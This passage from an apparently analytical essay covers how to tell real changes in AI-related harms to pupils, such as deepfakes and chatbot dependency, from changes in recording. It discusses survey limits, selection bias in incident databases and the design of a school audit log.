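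Banerji reported gaps in educators' knowledge in November 2026. These gaps probably lower the share of deepfake incidents that schools notice, because staff who don't know what a nudify app does will miss some of the signs. If schools respond with training, the number of incidents they record should rise over the next year or two, even if pupils make no more deepfakes than before.

The best survey for judging a channel would anonymously ask pupils about their own experience in a fixed period, using the same wording before and after the channel opens. Even then, if 2 percent of pupils who had never been targeted ticked yes by mistake or as a joke, they would account for about a third of a 6 percent result. The survey would also miss victims who don't know the picture exists.

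Sample size is a harder limit. Researchers would need about 23,000 pupils in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 5.4 percent, the same 10 percent reduction as in the district example. In practice they would need more, because incidents cluster within schools. Governments are better placed than schools to find out whether harm has fallen, because a national survey might detect a modest change, while a single school could detect only a very large one.

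### How an incident database selects its cases

Public incident databases depend on many of the same steps as official records, so they are a less independent check on those records than they seem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis of cases involving children, covers 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's AI incident monitor and the rest from two smaller databases.

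An incident was included only if it had become public, for instance through a news story, a lawsuit or a regulator's action. A deepfake that a head teacher dealt with quietly would therefore be left out. AI also had to be materially involved, at least one person affected had to be under 18, and the report of the incident had to contain enough detail for the researchers to classify both the harm and the failure behind it.

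The filters let some harms through more easily than others. In a hypothetical example, 100 pupils are victims of deepfakes and 10,000 become dependent on a chatbot. Journalists learn of one in ten deepfake cases, because these involve a picture, a victim and often a police investigation. They learn of only one in 2,000 dependency cases, because dependency grows slowly and in private. The database would list ten cases of deepfakes and five of dependency, so the rarer harm would look twice as common.

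Sexualization was the most frequent specific harm to individual children in the real data, with 316 cases, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use had 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of what happens to children, because acute events that lead to legal action and are easy for the media to cover are more likely to be reported publicly. The same caution applies to their finding that incidents rose sharply from about 2020 and faster after 2022, because journalists were also writing far more about AI in those years.

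Classifying the incidents removes more information. The researchers gave each incident only one code for harm to the individual, so a girl whose classmates shun her over a fake nude counts only under sexualization, and the stigmatization category has no cases. In a sample of 150 incidents, agreement between coders was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on the type of failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. The researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

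The lesson of an incident can change when it is recorded in a database. The entry on the Baltimore County crisps case lists the lack of a human confirmation step as a contributing failure, although safety staff had cancelled the alert before the principal reported it. A designer who relied on the entry would add a human check that the district already had, and would still leave staff able to report an alert after it had been cancelled.

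Databases like this are useful for learning what can go wrong, including failures a designer would not have anticipated, but counting their entries cannot show whether a hotline or a new law is working.

### A short audit

An institution can get most of the evidence it needs to tell a change in behaviour from a change in recording by keeping one log, with a row for every case its staff notice, including those they handle with a talk. Each row should give the dates, how the case came to light, what staff first called it, who decided where it went and why, and how it ended. Nguyen and Tallon advise against overwriting earlier entries and prefer fixed options to free text. A shared case number lets the school match its log with police records, though arranging the data-sharing agreement can take a long time. The log should start at least a year before a new reporting channel opens, preferably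 earlier.

The totals need breaking down by seriousness and by pupils' race, sex and disability. Seriousness can be judged from simple facts, such as the number of victims, how far the picture spread, whether there were threats and whether the pupil had done it before. If referrals doubled and every extra one concerned a single deleted picture, the total alone would not show that the extra cases were minor. Comparisons of referrals and suspensions between groups should use cases of similar seriousness. Small schools will have to pool their figures, because a school that averages four cases a year will often have two in one year and six in the next by chance.

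An outside reviewer should read a random sample of the cases that staff did not refer, without knowing what happened afterwards. The district example would have 270 of these cases in the second year. If the reviewer read 50 and found nothing serious, about 14 of the 270 could still be serious. Reading 100 and finding nothing serious would reduce that to about six.

The audit should include victims' outcomes because a referral can be recorded as a success without helping the girl. A follow-up like the one proposed for diversion programmes should also cover whether she has missed school and whether she would report it again. Her willingness to report again matters for everyone else, because if victims regret using a channel, soon fewer of them will use it. The audit should also record how much school the accused pupils missed.

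The institution should decide how it will respond to the results before it sees them, or it will be tempted to explain away the awkward ones.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The sample of unreferred cases contains serious ones, or victims say they had nobody to tell | Widen the channel, by lowering the threshold for those cases or adding a way to report |
| Most extra referrals are minor, and victims do no better than when the school handled similar cases | Narrow it, by raising the threshold or excluding the minor categories |
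| Staff refer one group more often than another for equally serious acts | Narrow staff discretion with written criteria, and have a second person review referrals |
| Narrowing has not stopped the harm to pupils, and the channel finds hardly any serious cases that other routes would miss | Close it |

Several of these results can appear together. A hotline may miss serious cases and also send too many trivial ones to the police. The institution should then lower the threshold for threats and repeated targeting and raise it for a single picture. Institutions should take the most care when closing a channel, because some pupils may have used it only for advice and will not appear among the serious cases. Those pupils should have somewhere else to get advice before the channel closes.
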